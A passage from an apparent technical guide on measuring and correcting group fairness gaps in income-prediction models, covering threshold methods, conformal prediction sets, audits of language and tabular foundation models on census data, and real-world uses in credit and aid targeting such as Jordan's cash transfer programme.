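Real models produce many scores, so their thresholds can be finer and need less randomness. But a correction can still close a gap without helping anyone. A developer who wants the correction to help women has to add a requirement, such as keeping the total number of selections at 620. Under demographic parity, the model would then select 310 women and 310 men, with an accuracy of 73.1%.

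### The cost on national data

Ding and colleagues tested fair representations and separate thresholds on the national ACSIncome data. They used boosted trees as the classifier and aimed for demographic parity between White and Black people. They applied each method to the whole country and to each state separately, then pooled the states' results. The gaps are in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
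|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Nationally, separate thresholds removed almost the whole gap and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 14% more mistakes. Fair representations lowered accuracy by 3 points and left 94% of the gap. The gap may have remained because the method matches only the groups' average probabilities, leaving other differences that boosted trees can use.

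Whether losing 2.5 points of accuracy is acceptable depends on how much the gap matters. Kher and colleagues rate a model by its accuracy minus λ times its gap, where λ is a policy preference that the decision-maker must supply. By this measure, the national thresholds beat the uncorrected model if λ is above 0.14, so they suit anyone willing to give up one point of accuracy to close seven points of the gap. Fair representations are never the best choice here, because thresholds give both higher accuracy and a smaller gap.

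Results differ widely between states, which the national average does not show. Ding and colleagues found that thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and nearly 5 in others. Fair representations reduced the gap by 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others.

### One correction or fifty

Ding and colleagues point out that correcting each state separately gives higher accuracy than correcting the whole country at once. Most of this advantage comes from training a separate model for each state, which raised accuracy by 1.1 points even without a fairness correction. Enforcing parity then lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, almost the same drop as nationally.

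The more important difference is that national thresholds equalize selection rates over the whole country, while state thresholds equalize them within each state. National thresholds can therefore leave White people with a higher rate in some states and Black people with a higher rate in others, and state thresholds can leave a national gap. Suppose a model selects 40% of both groups in one state and 20% of both in another. If 50% of White people and 60% of Black people live in the first state, the national rates are 30% and 32%. This effect could explain the gap of −0.6 points in the table.

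A lender that compares applicants from the whole country has a reason to correct nationally, while a state agency is responsible only for its own residents. State thresholds are harder to estimate where a group is small, and they may not produce parity if the model is later used elsewhere. They can also lead to different decisions for two people of the same race with the same score who live in different states.

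### The comparison of 11,000 models

Ding and colleagues conjectured that, on their datasets, no method would beat applying separate thresholds to the best available model. They suspected that boosted trees come close to the lowest possible error rate. If so, a theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro implies that the thresholds are close to optimal.

Cruz and Hardt (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) tested the idea using equalized odds. They combined four standard model types with five fairness methods that work before or during training, including fair representations and both versions of the reductions method. This gave 20 algorithms, including the four uncorrected models. They trained each algorithm 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per test. Ten of the 11 tests used ACSIncome and its four related tasks, each with four racial groups and again with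 two. The other test used a survey of medical spending.

Earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers often used different underlying models for the competing methods, so a new method could perform better merely because its model was better. They also compared methods that had removed different amounts of the gap.

Cruz and Hardt dealt with both problems by "unprocessing" the models. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% and an error-rate gap of 30 points, while a fairness-trained model has 79% and 5 points, so neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing sets the fairness-trained model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, regardless of fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 80%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Adjusting the ordinary model's group thresholds until its gap is also 5 points will then probably leave its accuracy above 79%.

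For each dataset, the researchers chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes. On held-out data from every dataset, these adjusted versions matched or beat all 1,000 trained models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Fair representations could achieve small gaps on ACSIncome, but with a large loss of accuracy.

On ACSIncome, the chosen model used ordinary boosted trees. On three of the related tasks, it used boosted trees trained with a fairness method, so such methods can sometimes improve the scores themselves. Extra computation may be part of the reason, since the full reductions method took about ten times as long to train as boosted trees alone.

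The result is strong evidence for survey data like these. It is more credible because Hardt co-invented the thresholds and Cruz co-invented a competing method that modifies boosted trees. But they could test only methods with usable public software, and they didn't test images or text. The conclusion also applies only where the decision-maker is allowed to use group membership.

### Later tests

In a 2025 comparison of seven methods, including separate thresholds, Simson and colleagues found that none was consistently best, though fair representations often ranked well. These results seem to contradict Cruz and Hardt's claim but don't test it directly, because Simson and colleagues applied thresholds to logistic regression instead of the most accurate model available and ranked the methods without unprocessing them. Without that step, a method that gives up a lot of accuracy for a small gap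 can rank highly on fairness. The results are more useful as a warning that corrections often do little, since many changed a model's accuracy or fairness measures by no more than 0.01.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold program to 100,000 records from the national American Community Survey. Among racial groups with at least 30 people, the largest demographic parity gap fell from 30.2 to 7.8 points with boosted trees, from 30.1 to 11.4 with logistic regression, and from 27.6 to 17.7 with random forests, which average many decision trees. When smaller groups were included, the gap with boosted trees seemed to grow from 30.2 to 37.3 points, but this result was determined by the five people in the test data coded as Alaska Native and the 25 in a combined American Indian and Alaska Native category.

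Narla found other ways for the method to go wrong:

- **Reusing the training data.** Random forests nearly memorize their training records, so thresholds chosen on those records work badly for new people. On a small dataset of students' grades, such thresholds widened a forest's gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points, while thresholds chosen on held-out records reduced it to 0.7.
- **Correcting a gap that hardly exists.** In three of the four cases where the original gap was below 5 points, the correction widened it.
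- **Leaving the randomness uncontrolled.** The program decides some cases at random, so the results changed from run to run until Narla fixed the random seed.

Accuracy on the income data fell by at most 3.5 points, but that drop reflects both the fairness correction and a switch from the standard threshold to maximizing balanced accuracy. The same switch had a large effect on a set of consumer loans. The boosted trees had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and the corrected ones reached parity by raising that share to about 40% in every income group, twice the true default rate.

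### Objections to separate thresholds

Separate thresholds require the decision-maker to know each person's protected attribute and act on it. Many organisations don't record race, and using it in a decision may be illegal. The reductions method, by contrast, can use the attribute in training and leave it out of the finished model.

However, a model that isn't given sex as an input can select more women only by favouring features that are common among them. If it raises the scores of nurses and lowers those of engineers, it also helps male nurses and harms female engineers. The model still treats men and women differently on average, but through proxies, and it sometimes helps the wrong people. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, instead recommend training the model with the protected attribute, so that its scores are as informative as possible, and making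 the correction afterwards.

Another objection is that people with equal scores get unequal treatment. In the example above, the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity selects every woman with a score of 0.55 but only 24% of men with that score. Even two men with identical records can get different decisions. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies are unavoidable when post-processing enforces equal selection rates on groups that differ.

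Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that the unequal standards come from demographic parity, not from the thresholds. The calculation for the reductions method showed that penalizing the gap during training can also lead to different standards for men and women, and separate thresholds at least make the difference visible. This is a good defence of the method, but it gives someone who rejects unequal standards no reason to accept them.

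A better defense of a lower threshold for women is that the same score may not mean the same chance of a high income for women and men. If the survey understates some wives' earnings, a woman with a score of 0.45 may have an even chance of being above the income cutoff, and a lower threshold would correct for that error. But this argument justifies a correction only as large as the error in the labels, which may be much smaller than the correction needed to close the gap.

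One possible compromise is to correct the gap only partly. Cruz and Hardt's software lets the developer choose how large a gap to tolerate, and in their illustration a tolerance of 5 points made random decisions unnecessary. They also mention researchers who would use unequal error rates only for diagnosis. On that view, a large gap is a reason to look for better features or more reliable labels before changing anyone's threshold.

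### Letting the model abstain

A model can also leave difficult cases undecided and pass them to a person. Rava and colleagues use this option to control the false selection rate, which is the share of people placed in a class who don't belong there. For people predicted to be above the cutoff, this rate is 1 minus precision.

Suppose a woman has a score of 0.7 and the developer accepts a false selection rate of 20%. The method checks the women in a set-aside sample who score at least 0.7. If 25% of them have incomes at or below the income cutoff, it makes no prediction for her and leaves the case undecided. If the figure for men is 15%, a man with the same score gets a prediction of "above". The error guarantee doesn't require accurate scores, because poor scores mainly increase the number of undecided cases.

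On UCI Adult, Rava and colleagues compared this method with a rule that ignored sex when setting the threshold. At target rates from 5% to 30%, that rule met the targets overall and for men, but not for women. The group-adjusted method met them for both sexes, although at some targets it left slightly more people undecided.

Abstention avoids some wrong decisions but adds delay, paperwork and staff time. An auditor should therefore compare across groups both the share of people the model leaves undecided and the error rate among the rest. The human reviewers may also be biased.

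### Prediction sets

When there are several income brackets, a model can give a set of possible brackets instead of one. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true bracket at a chosen rate, usually 90%. For each person in a set-aside sample, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the person's true bracket. If 90% of these probabilities are at least 0.08, the set for a new person contains every bracket with a probability of at least 0.08.

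The 90% is an average, so the sets might contain the correct answer for 92% of White people but only 80% of Black people. A common remedy is to repeat the calculation within each group, which gives every group the same coverage.

The disadvantaged group may also be one nobody thought to check. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a method that searches for groups with low coverage. They tested it on 20,000 ACSIncome records with four income brackets, after corrupting the labels of men aged 17 to 26 and women aged 47 to 56. Their method covered 89.8% of this combined group, compared with 83.9% for an earlier method, and the average prediction set grew from 3.17 to 3.31 brackets.

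Sets averaging 3.31 of the four income brackets do little to narrow down a person's income. Overall, the sets contained the correct bracket for 93.6% of people. Because the brackets are equally common, leaving out brackets at random would achieve the same coverage with an average of 3.74 brackets per set.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether equal coverage helps the people it is meant to protect. They gave the prediction sets to a language model standing in for a human decision-maker and measured how much its accuracy improved for each group. On ACSIncome, the task was to choose a person's income bracket, and the groups were defined by race.

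| | Average set size | Accuracy of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| No set | – | 14.6% |
| One calculation for everyone | 5.35 brackets | 20.3% |
| Separate calculation for each group | 7.16 brackets | 14.7% |

Equal coverage made the sets so large that almost all of their benefit disappeared, and it hardly affected how unequally the groups benefited. Liu and colleagues measure this inequality by how much more the odds of a correct answer improved for the most-helped group than for the least-helped. The inequality was 32.6% with one calculation for everyone and 30.9% with separate calculations for each group.

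Equal coverage did worse in earlier trials with people, which Cresswell and colleagues ran on three other tasks. Separate calculations raised the inequality from 26% to 51% when people identified occupations from photographs, from 12% to 33% when they used biographies, and from 1% to 28% when they identified emotions in speech. A likely reason is that equal coverage requires larger sets for the groups that are harder to predict, so those groups get the least useful answers.

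Liu and colleagues recommend aiming for prediction sets of similar size instead. One way is to do the calculations separately for clusters of similar answers, such as income brackets that are equally hard to predict, rather than for racial groups. On ACSIncome, this produced sets averaging 5.33 brackets, with almost the same overall coverage.

The income result is weaker evidence than the human trials because the language model was so bad at the task. Even with the more useful sets, it was right only 20.3% of the time, while the top guess of the classifier that produced the sets was right 31% of the time.

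## Auditing language models and pretrained tabular models on the task

The classifiers in the earlier sections learned the income task from thousands of labelled census records. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can attempt the task without labelled records when given a written description of a person and asked about their income. Pretrained tabular models have learned from many other tables and need only some labelled rows as examples. An auditor can apply the usual fairness metrics to both, but the measured gaps may also depend on the wording of the question and the choice of examples.

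### From a record to a prompt

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, introduced folktexts, a Python package that turns American Community Survey records into prompts, the texts that a language model receives. Each prompt names the population, lists facts about one person and asks a question. A shortened prompt could look like this:

> This person took part in a 2018 survey of US residents. Age: 50. Sex: male. Occupation: electrician. Weekly hours: 40. Was the person's yearly income (A) at most $50,000 or (B) more than $50,000? Answer:

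The simplest way to get a prediction is to read the letter the model writes. folktexts computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If "B" has a probability of 0.30 and "A" 0.20, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, folktexts also repeats the question with the answers swapped and averages the two scores. The prompt can instead ask the model to state the probability as a number.

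Other researchers word their prompts differently. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) lists a person's features but leaves out sex and race, so any remaining gap must come through proxies. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) describes the person in a narrative and tells the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible, so the measured gap reflects both the model and the instruction.

### Gaps by sex and race

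DecodingTrust, a 2023 collection of tests for OpenAI's GPT models, included an early fairness test on UCI Adult. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when the groups in the test data had equal base rates, but it had larger gaps between groups when the base rates differed. *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024) tested whether including fairness definitions and a few labelled examples in the prompt makes predictions fairer. Liu, Gautam, Ma and Lakkaraju (2024) compared language models with conventional classifiers and found that the language models had larger gaps between groups than random forests did on the same data.

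*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on UCI Adult with newer models. The language models in the table received no labelled examples. The figures for conventional models are averages over logistic regression, random forests, a support vector machine and a neural network. All gaps are in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap, sex | True positive rate gap, sex | Demographic parity gap, race | True positive rate gap, race |
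|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifiers | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.7% | 29.0 | 14.2 | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.0% | 44.5 | 49.2 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 25.0 | 28.9 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 26.2 | 31.6 | 16.3 | 21.9 |

Every language model had larger gaps than the conventional classifiers and a demographic parity gap by sex that exceeded the 19-point difference in the data. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the five but had the second-largest gaps in true positive rates. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

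The labels may explain part of the gap by sex. Some records in UCI Adult may count a couple's joint income as the wife's. A language model that estimates only her own income would then miss many wives labeled as high earners, while a conventional classifier can learn this pattern from the training data.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on the labelled records, gives a language model the same opportunity. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose to 87.1%, its demographic parity gap by sex fell to 16.8 points, and its gap in true positive rates fell to 5.5 points. These changes fit the joint-income explanation, but fine-tuning could also have corrected stereotyped guesses about women's incomes.

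### How examples and test records change the gap

A few-shot prompt includes some labelled records before the one to be classified. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples, chosen in eight ways. The demographic parity gap by sex ranged from 8.8 to 22.0 points. Both extremes came from the same search method, with different requirements for the mix of groups and labels. The gap was 12.8 points when all 16 examples were high-earning women, compared with 15.6 points for a balanced set.

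One of the eight methods changes some examples' labels to weaken the link between group and income. In the test by race, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 83.4% to 53.6%, while the demographic parity gap stayed at about 16 points.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, without examples, the models it tested did no better than chance on UCI Adult and had almost no racial gap. Examples improved accuracy but introduced gaps, which varied more with the method of choosing examples than with the model. A small gap may therefore mean only that the model can't do the task.

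The choice of test records also affects the measured demographic parity gap. Researchers often test language models on equal numbers of high- and low-earning women and men. The base rate is then 50% for both sexes, so each group's selection rate is the average of its true and false positive rates. This removes the part of the gap that comes from unequal base rates. For GPT-4o-mini without examples, the gap by sex was 14.3 points on 512 balanced records and 25.8 points on 512 randomly chosen ones. Either figure can be useful, but comparing one model's balanced result with another's unbalanced result is misleading.

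Balancing shouldn't systematically change true positive rates, because these depend only on the high earners in each group. Averaged over the eight methods of choosing examples, the gap by sex was similar, at 8.9 points on random records and 9.3 on balanced ones. The gap by race rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, but chance could account for much of that increase, because a random sample of 512 contains only about a dozen high earners who aren't White.

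### Calibration by race

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on 160,000 ACSIncome records without giving them labelled examples. To measure calibration, they sorted people into ten score ranges and compared the average score in each range with the share of people whose income was actually above the cutoff. The calibration error is the average difference between the two, weighted by the number of people in each range.

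| | Calibration error, lettered answers | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated probability | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 74% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 69% | 0.25 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 54% |

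Boosted trees trained on 1.5 million records had an AUC of 0.90, an accuracy of 82% and almost no calibration error. The language models ranked people fairly well, but their scores were poor estimates of probability. When the questions had lettered answers, base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave most people scores near 0.5. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, often gave scores near 0 or 1. Asking for a number instead usually improved the instruction-tuned models' calibration but slightly lowered their AUC, probably in part because they stated only a few different numbers, so many people had tied scores.

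Racial differences in scores were largest for two instruction-tuned models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. At the same true chance of a high income, Black people's scores were lower than Asian people's by an average of 0.17 with Mixtral and 0.13 with Yi. If an Asian person scored 0.60 with Mixtral, a Black person with the same chance would score about 0.43 and fall below a decision threshold of 0.5. Asking GPT-4o mini for a number reduced both its overall calibration error and the differences between racial groups.

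Average errors can make a model look biased in favour of Black people even when it treats everyone identically. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, when 45% of White people and 30% of Black people earn more than the cutoff. It overestimates White people's chances by 5 percentage points and Black people's by 20. Cruz and colleagues found this pattern in base models, whose average errors favoured Black people, while those of most instruction-tuned models disadvantaged them. An auditor should therefore compare people with the same score as well as group averages.

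Cruz and colleagues also shuffled each feature among the test records and measured how much AUC fell. Shuffling race had the smallest effect on average. This doesn't show that the models ignored race, because a feature can change people's scores without making the ranking more accurate.

### Memorised records

UCI Adult has been online since 1996, so language models have probably encountered copies of it in their training text. A model that remembers a person's label can give the right answer without predicting anything. An auditor can check for this in several ways:

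- **Completing rows.** Give the model several consecutive rows from the original file and ask for the next one. An exact match on many rows is strong evidence of memorisation.
- **Filling in one value.** Hide the survey weight, which is usually a number of five or six digits, and ask for it. Guessing a capital gain of zero or "United States" as the native country proves little, because most rows have those values.
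- **Changing the records.** Alter details that should hardly affect income, such as adding a year to each age, and see whether accuracy drops sharply.
- **Using newer data.** Test the model on a survey year that the Census Bureau published after the model's training text was collected, with a similar cutoff percentile.

The prompt can also help a model recall a row. The DecodingTrust prompts include the survey weight, which almost identifies the record. Leaving the weight out reduces this risk.

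Li and colleagues couldn't rule out memorisation, but argue that it would more likely help the language models, which still did worse than conventional classifiers. This argument supports their conclusion about accuracy but is less reassuring about fairness, because remembering the correct labels would shrink the gaps in true and false positive rates. The model could have larger gaps on people whose records it had never seen.

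### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor gives a model two copies of a record that differ only in the stated sex or race and checks whether the prediction changes. This isolates the model's direct response to the changed attribute, which a group metric can't do. The test doesn't need income labels, and small groups are less of a problem because each record serves as its own comparison.

A 2026 version of Chhikara and colleagues' paper applied this test to small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. On UCI Adult, the female and male copies of each person got the same prediction in an average of 62% of pairs when the prompt didn't mention fairness, and 99% when it included an instruction to treat such pairs alike. But both copies were in the same prompt, so the models could compare them directly. In normal use, a model gets only one version of a person, so neither figure shows how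 often a person's stated sex would change a real decision.

The researchers also gave the models batches of 12 people, with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women and men, and asked for group fairness. A batch passed if the selection rates for women and men differed by at most 20 percentage points. With this instruction, the average pass rate rose from 61% to 66%, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 58.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

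A model that ignores the stated sex passes every paired test, but can still select far fewer women through proxies. The test also can't detect whether a model makes more mistakes for one group. Conversely, if changing "female" to "male" flips equally many decisions in each direction, the group's selection rate stays the same even though individual decisions depend on sex. The auditor should therefore count the flips in each direction. The auditor should also compare scores, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.5.

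In UCI Adult, changing only the sex column can leave a man with the relationship "Wife", and the model may react to the contradiction. Merging "Husband" and "Wife" into "spouse" avoids this. Rewording each record without changing its meaning also provides a useful baseline. If a model changes 8% of its answers after rewording and 9% after the person's sex is changed, it may not be responding to sex.

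### Pretrained tabular models

A pretrained tabular model, or tabular foundation model, works with rows and columns instead of sentences. It learns how features tend to relate to labels by training on a large collection of tables, often artificial ones. To use it on ACSIncome, an analyst supplies labelled records as examples, along with the records of the people to classify. The model predicts all of these people's labels at once, without retraining.

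Because there is no training step for a new task, developers can't add a fairness penalty there. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, put the penalty into the original training instead. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows. For each table, the training worked as follows:

1. Pick a random feature to act as the protected attribute, remove it from the other features and, if it is a number, divide its values into groups.
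2. Split the rows into examples, which show the label and the group, and test rows, which hide both.
3. Predict the label and the group of each test row from the same internal representation.
4. Adjust the representation so that the label becomes easier to predict and the group harder. A setting called λ controls how much the second aim counts.

An analyst using the finished model marks sex or race in the example records, but doesn't need to supply it for the people being classified.

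Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks, one for each combination of five prediction problems (ACSIncome and four related ones), three protected attributes (sex, race and age) and eight states. The figures are averages over all 120 tasks, 24 of which predict income. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
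|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 0.802 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| Boosted trees | 74.4% | 0.760 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, two pretrained models without a fairness penalty, were the most accurate, but their fairness gaps were about as large as those of boosted trees. With the fairness penalty λ set to 0.7, FairTFM matched logistic regression's accuracy with a 28% smaller demographic parity gap. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy more, to 68.8% on the national data. That is only a modest improvement over always guessing the more common label, which would be right about 63% of the time on average across the five prediction problems.

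The penalty probably doesn't explain all of FairTFM's disadvantage against TabPFNv2.5, because FairTFM is a much simpler model. On ten tasks, an otherwise similar model without the penalty ended training with about the same accuracy as FairTFM at λ = 0.7, but with larger gaps. On the income task in Alabama, a classifier could predict the protected attribute from the ordinary model's representation with an average AUC of 0.746. The AUC fell to 0.542, close to chance, for FairTFM at λ = 25, which suggests that the training had removed most of the proxy information.

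FairTFM was also competitive with the reductions method on the Alabama data, although the reductions method achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and error-rate gaps for age. FairTFM's advantage is that one trained model can handle many tasks, whereas the reductions method needs retraining for each. But FairTFM's results vary widely between tasks. At λ = 0.7, the average demographic parity gap was 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 13, so anyone planning to use the model on a particular state and group would still have to measure the gap for that state and group.

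## Applying the audit to income estimates used on people

Outside the census task, estimated incomes help decide who gets a credit card and who gets cash from the state. Two uses are well documented in public sources: US card issuers use the estimates to check whether customers can afford their payments, and governments use proxy means tests to allocate aid where few people have a recorded income.

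### Credit card issuers

Before opening an account or raising a credit limit, a US card issuer must consider whether the customer can make the minimum payments, under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z)* (2013). In its official commentary on the rule, the Bureau allows issuers to use income information from the applicant, information from other companies, or an estimate from an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound model".

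In *Credit CARD Act of 2009*, a commentary on the credit bureau Experian's website, Michel (2011) wrote that the company was developing two income models to support the Act's requirements. The commentary shows that issuers may use estimates like these, but not how many do or how the errors differ between groups.

The income applicants can count also differs from ACSIncome's label. Those aged 21 or over can include money they can reasonably expect to access, such as a partner's salary paid regularly into a joint account. A parent without a job might therefore have a qualifying income of $80,000, but ACSIncome's filters would exclude that parent. A model of personal income would underestimate what such people can count, and most of them are probably women.

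### Proxy means tests

A proxy means test estimates how well off a household is from facts that officials can check. Analysts first survey some households' spending in detail and fit a formula that predicts spending from household size, education, housing and possessions. Officials then collect the same facts from applicants, apply the formula, and give aid to the households with the lowest estimates. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests.

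Aid researchers report exclusion error, the share of poor households that the test misses, and inclusion error, the share of selected households that aren't poor. If "poor" is the positive class, exclusion error is 1 minus the true positive rate, and inclusion error is 1 minus precision.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites average error rates of about 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion for a basic test in nine African countries. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 households were poor, the test would select about 89 households, 56 of them poor, and miss the other 144 poor ones. It selects so few partly because a regression's predictions vary less than real spending, so few households have an estimate below the poverty line. An agency can find more of the poor by raising the line, but it will also select more households that aren't poor.

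Errors in working programmes also depend on the budget. A Church of Sweden report gives an exclusion error of 96% for Guatemala's proxy means test, and errors above 70% for 12 of 25 schemes with low coverage. All four universal schemes in the comparison had errors below 10%. The comparison doesn't isolate the accuracy of the formulas, because a programme that can pay only 10% of households will miss at least half of the poorest 20% even if it ranks everyone perfectly. Universal schemes avoid most exclusion errors by also paying people who aren't poor, which costs more.

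Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, built tests from survey data for Malawi and Tanzania and found that errors in the data put small households at a disadvantage. This can happen when large households under-report their spending more than small ones do. The test then treats large households as poorer than they are, and small poor households lose places to them. The data used to check the test contain the same errors, so the check won't reveal the problem.

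Dietrich and colleagues also argue that missing a very poor household is worse than missing one just below the poverty line. They weight each household by

(poverty line / household's consumption per person)<sup>ρ</sup>,

where ρ expresses how much a society dislikes inequality. With ρ = 2, missing a household at half the poverty line counts four times as much as missing one at the line. A formula can therefore become more accurate and still do more harm, if it makes fewer mistakes but makes them about poorer people. In the two countries, errors in the data accounted for up to half of the welfare loss from mistargeting.

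*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) compares groups using a simpler metric, the share of a group predicted to be poor minus the share that is truly poor. If 30% of rural households are poor and the model predicts 25%, the result is −5 percentage points. Unlike the demographic parity gap, this metric allows for different poverty rates between groups. But it can be zero even if the model selects the wrong households, as long as it selects the right number, so an auditor also needs each group's exclusion error.

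### Jordan's cash transfers

Jordan's Unified Cash Transfer programme, still widely called Takaful, shows what an auditor can learn from a formula's weights. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs the programme with money and technical help from the World Bank. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023).

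The Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the weights, but Janz and Nimeh (2025) later published a version in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, based on a 2017–18 household survey. That version uses the sex, marital status, age and disability of the household head directly. The table shows the sum of the weights for a female head. The percentages are correct only if the formula predicts the logarithm of income, as the size of the weights suggests.

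| Household head, compared with a man | Sum of weights | Change in estimated income |
|---|---|---|
| Married woman | 0.12 | +13% |
| Widow | 0.06 | +7% |
| Divorced woman | 0.04 | +4% |
| Woman who has never married | 0.02 | +2% |

A higher estimate makes a household less likely to qualify, so these weights slightly disadvantage households headed by women. Yet the Fund told Human Rights Watch that such households were more likely to qualify, all else being equal. The two accounts may describe different versions of the weights, which the Fund also said were "constantly changing". The positive weights are based on comparing households with the same size, education, possessions and other recorded characteristics, so they don't mean that households headed by women are better off on average.

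Human Rights Watch's most serious finding about sex discrimination concerns how the Fund counts household members. It counts only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women, unlike men, generally can't pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse or their children. Suppose a Jordanian woman, her foreign husband and their three children live on 300 dinars a month. They have 60 dinars each, well below the 2018 poverty line of about 100, but the programme treats the woman as a household of one with 300 dinars. The Fund confirmed the rule, so this criticism doesn't depend on how representative the interviews were.

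Other complaints are about what the formula measures. High electricity use raises the estimate, although a poor family may use more because its flat is badly insulated. Owning a car also raises it, and with the published weights, one 20-year-old car adds about 0.25, or roughly 28%. Several villagers said they needed their cars to fetch water. The Fund replied that about a quarter of the households receiving payments own cars, and that only newer cars and businesses worth at least 3,000 dinars automatically exclude a household. Janz and Nimeh list eleven exclusion filters, which also cover land, buildings and membership of a professional union.

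The application form is another source of error. Applicants said it rejected expenses higher than their income, while the Fund said expenses could exceed income by about 20%. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had overstated their income or understated their expenses to get past the check. The programme ranks households by the higher of reported and estimated income, so a family that overstates its income can lose its place.

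In its reply, the World Bank called the programme "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan and said that it was helping to refine the formula. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) later described the programme as a "shining example". The reply doesn't refute the criticism, because a programme can redistribute money well on average and still exclude particular families unfairly. The 70 interviews show how the rules can fail but not how often. Exclusion errors for each group would show how often, and Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish the programme's error rates.

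The two organisations also disagree about whether to rank households at all. Human Rights Watch wants universal benefits for children, disabled people and the elderly, and cites an estimate that a modest package would cost under 1% of GDP in its first year and slightly over 2% by 2035. The World Bank says it also supports universal protection, but that targeting makes the best use of a limited budget. Even a perfect formula can't settle this, because it would still have left 280,000 of the 400,000 applicants without a place.

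### What carries over from the benchmark

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) used UCI Adult as a stand-in for lending data in its study of bias mitigation in finance. It imagined a card company that wants to advertise a premium card to high earners, and trained a model to find them. CDEI notes that the data are old, American and mostly about men, and says that a real project should look for better data. It accepts working hours as a "legitimate risk factor" that can justify targeting fewer women, but adds that shorter hours might result from social pressure.

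The exercise demonstrates reasonably well how to calculate metrics and apply corrections. But it provides no evidence about the size of the gaps at any card company, and the results might not even hold for British census data. Four differences between the benchmark and real use determine which findings an auditor can reuse.

A lender's model may use credit records, and Jordan's uses cars and electricity bills, so the proxies, the size of the gaps and the ranking of correction methods found in the census files need to be tested again. If base rates differ, an imperfect income model still cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, whatever features it uses. Deleting a protected attribute will probably also leave much of the gap in place, since housing and location can act as proxies just as occupation does.

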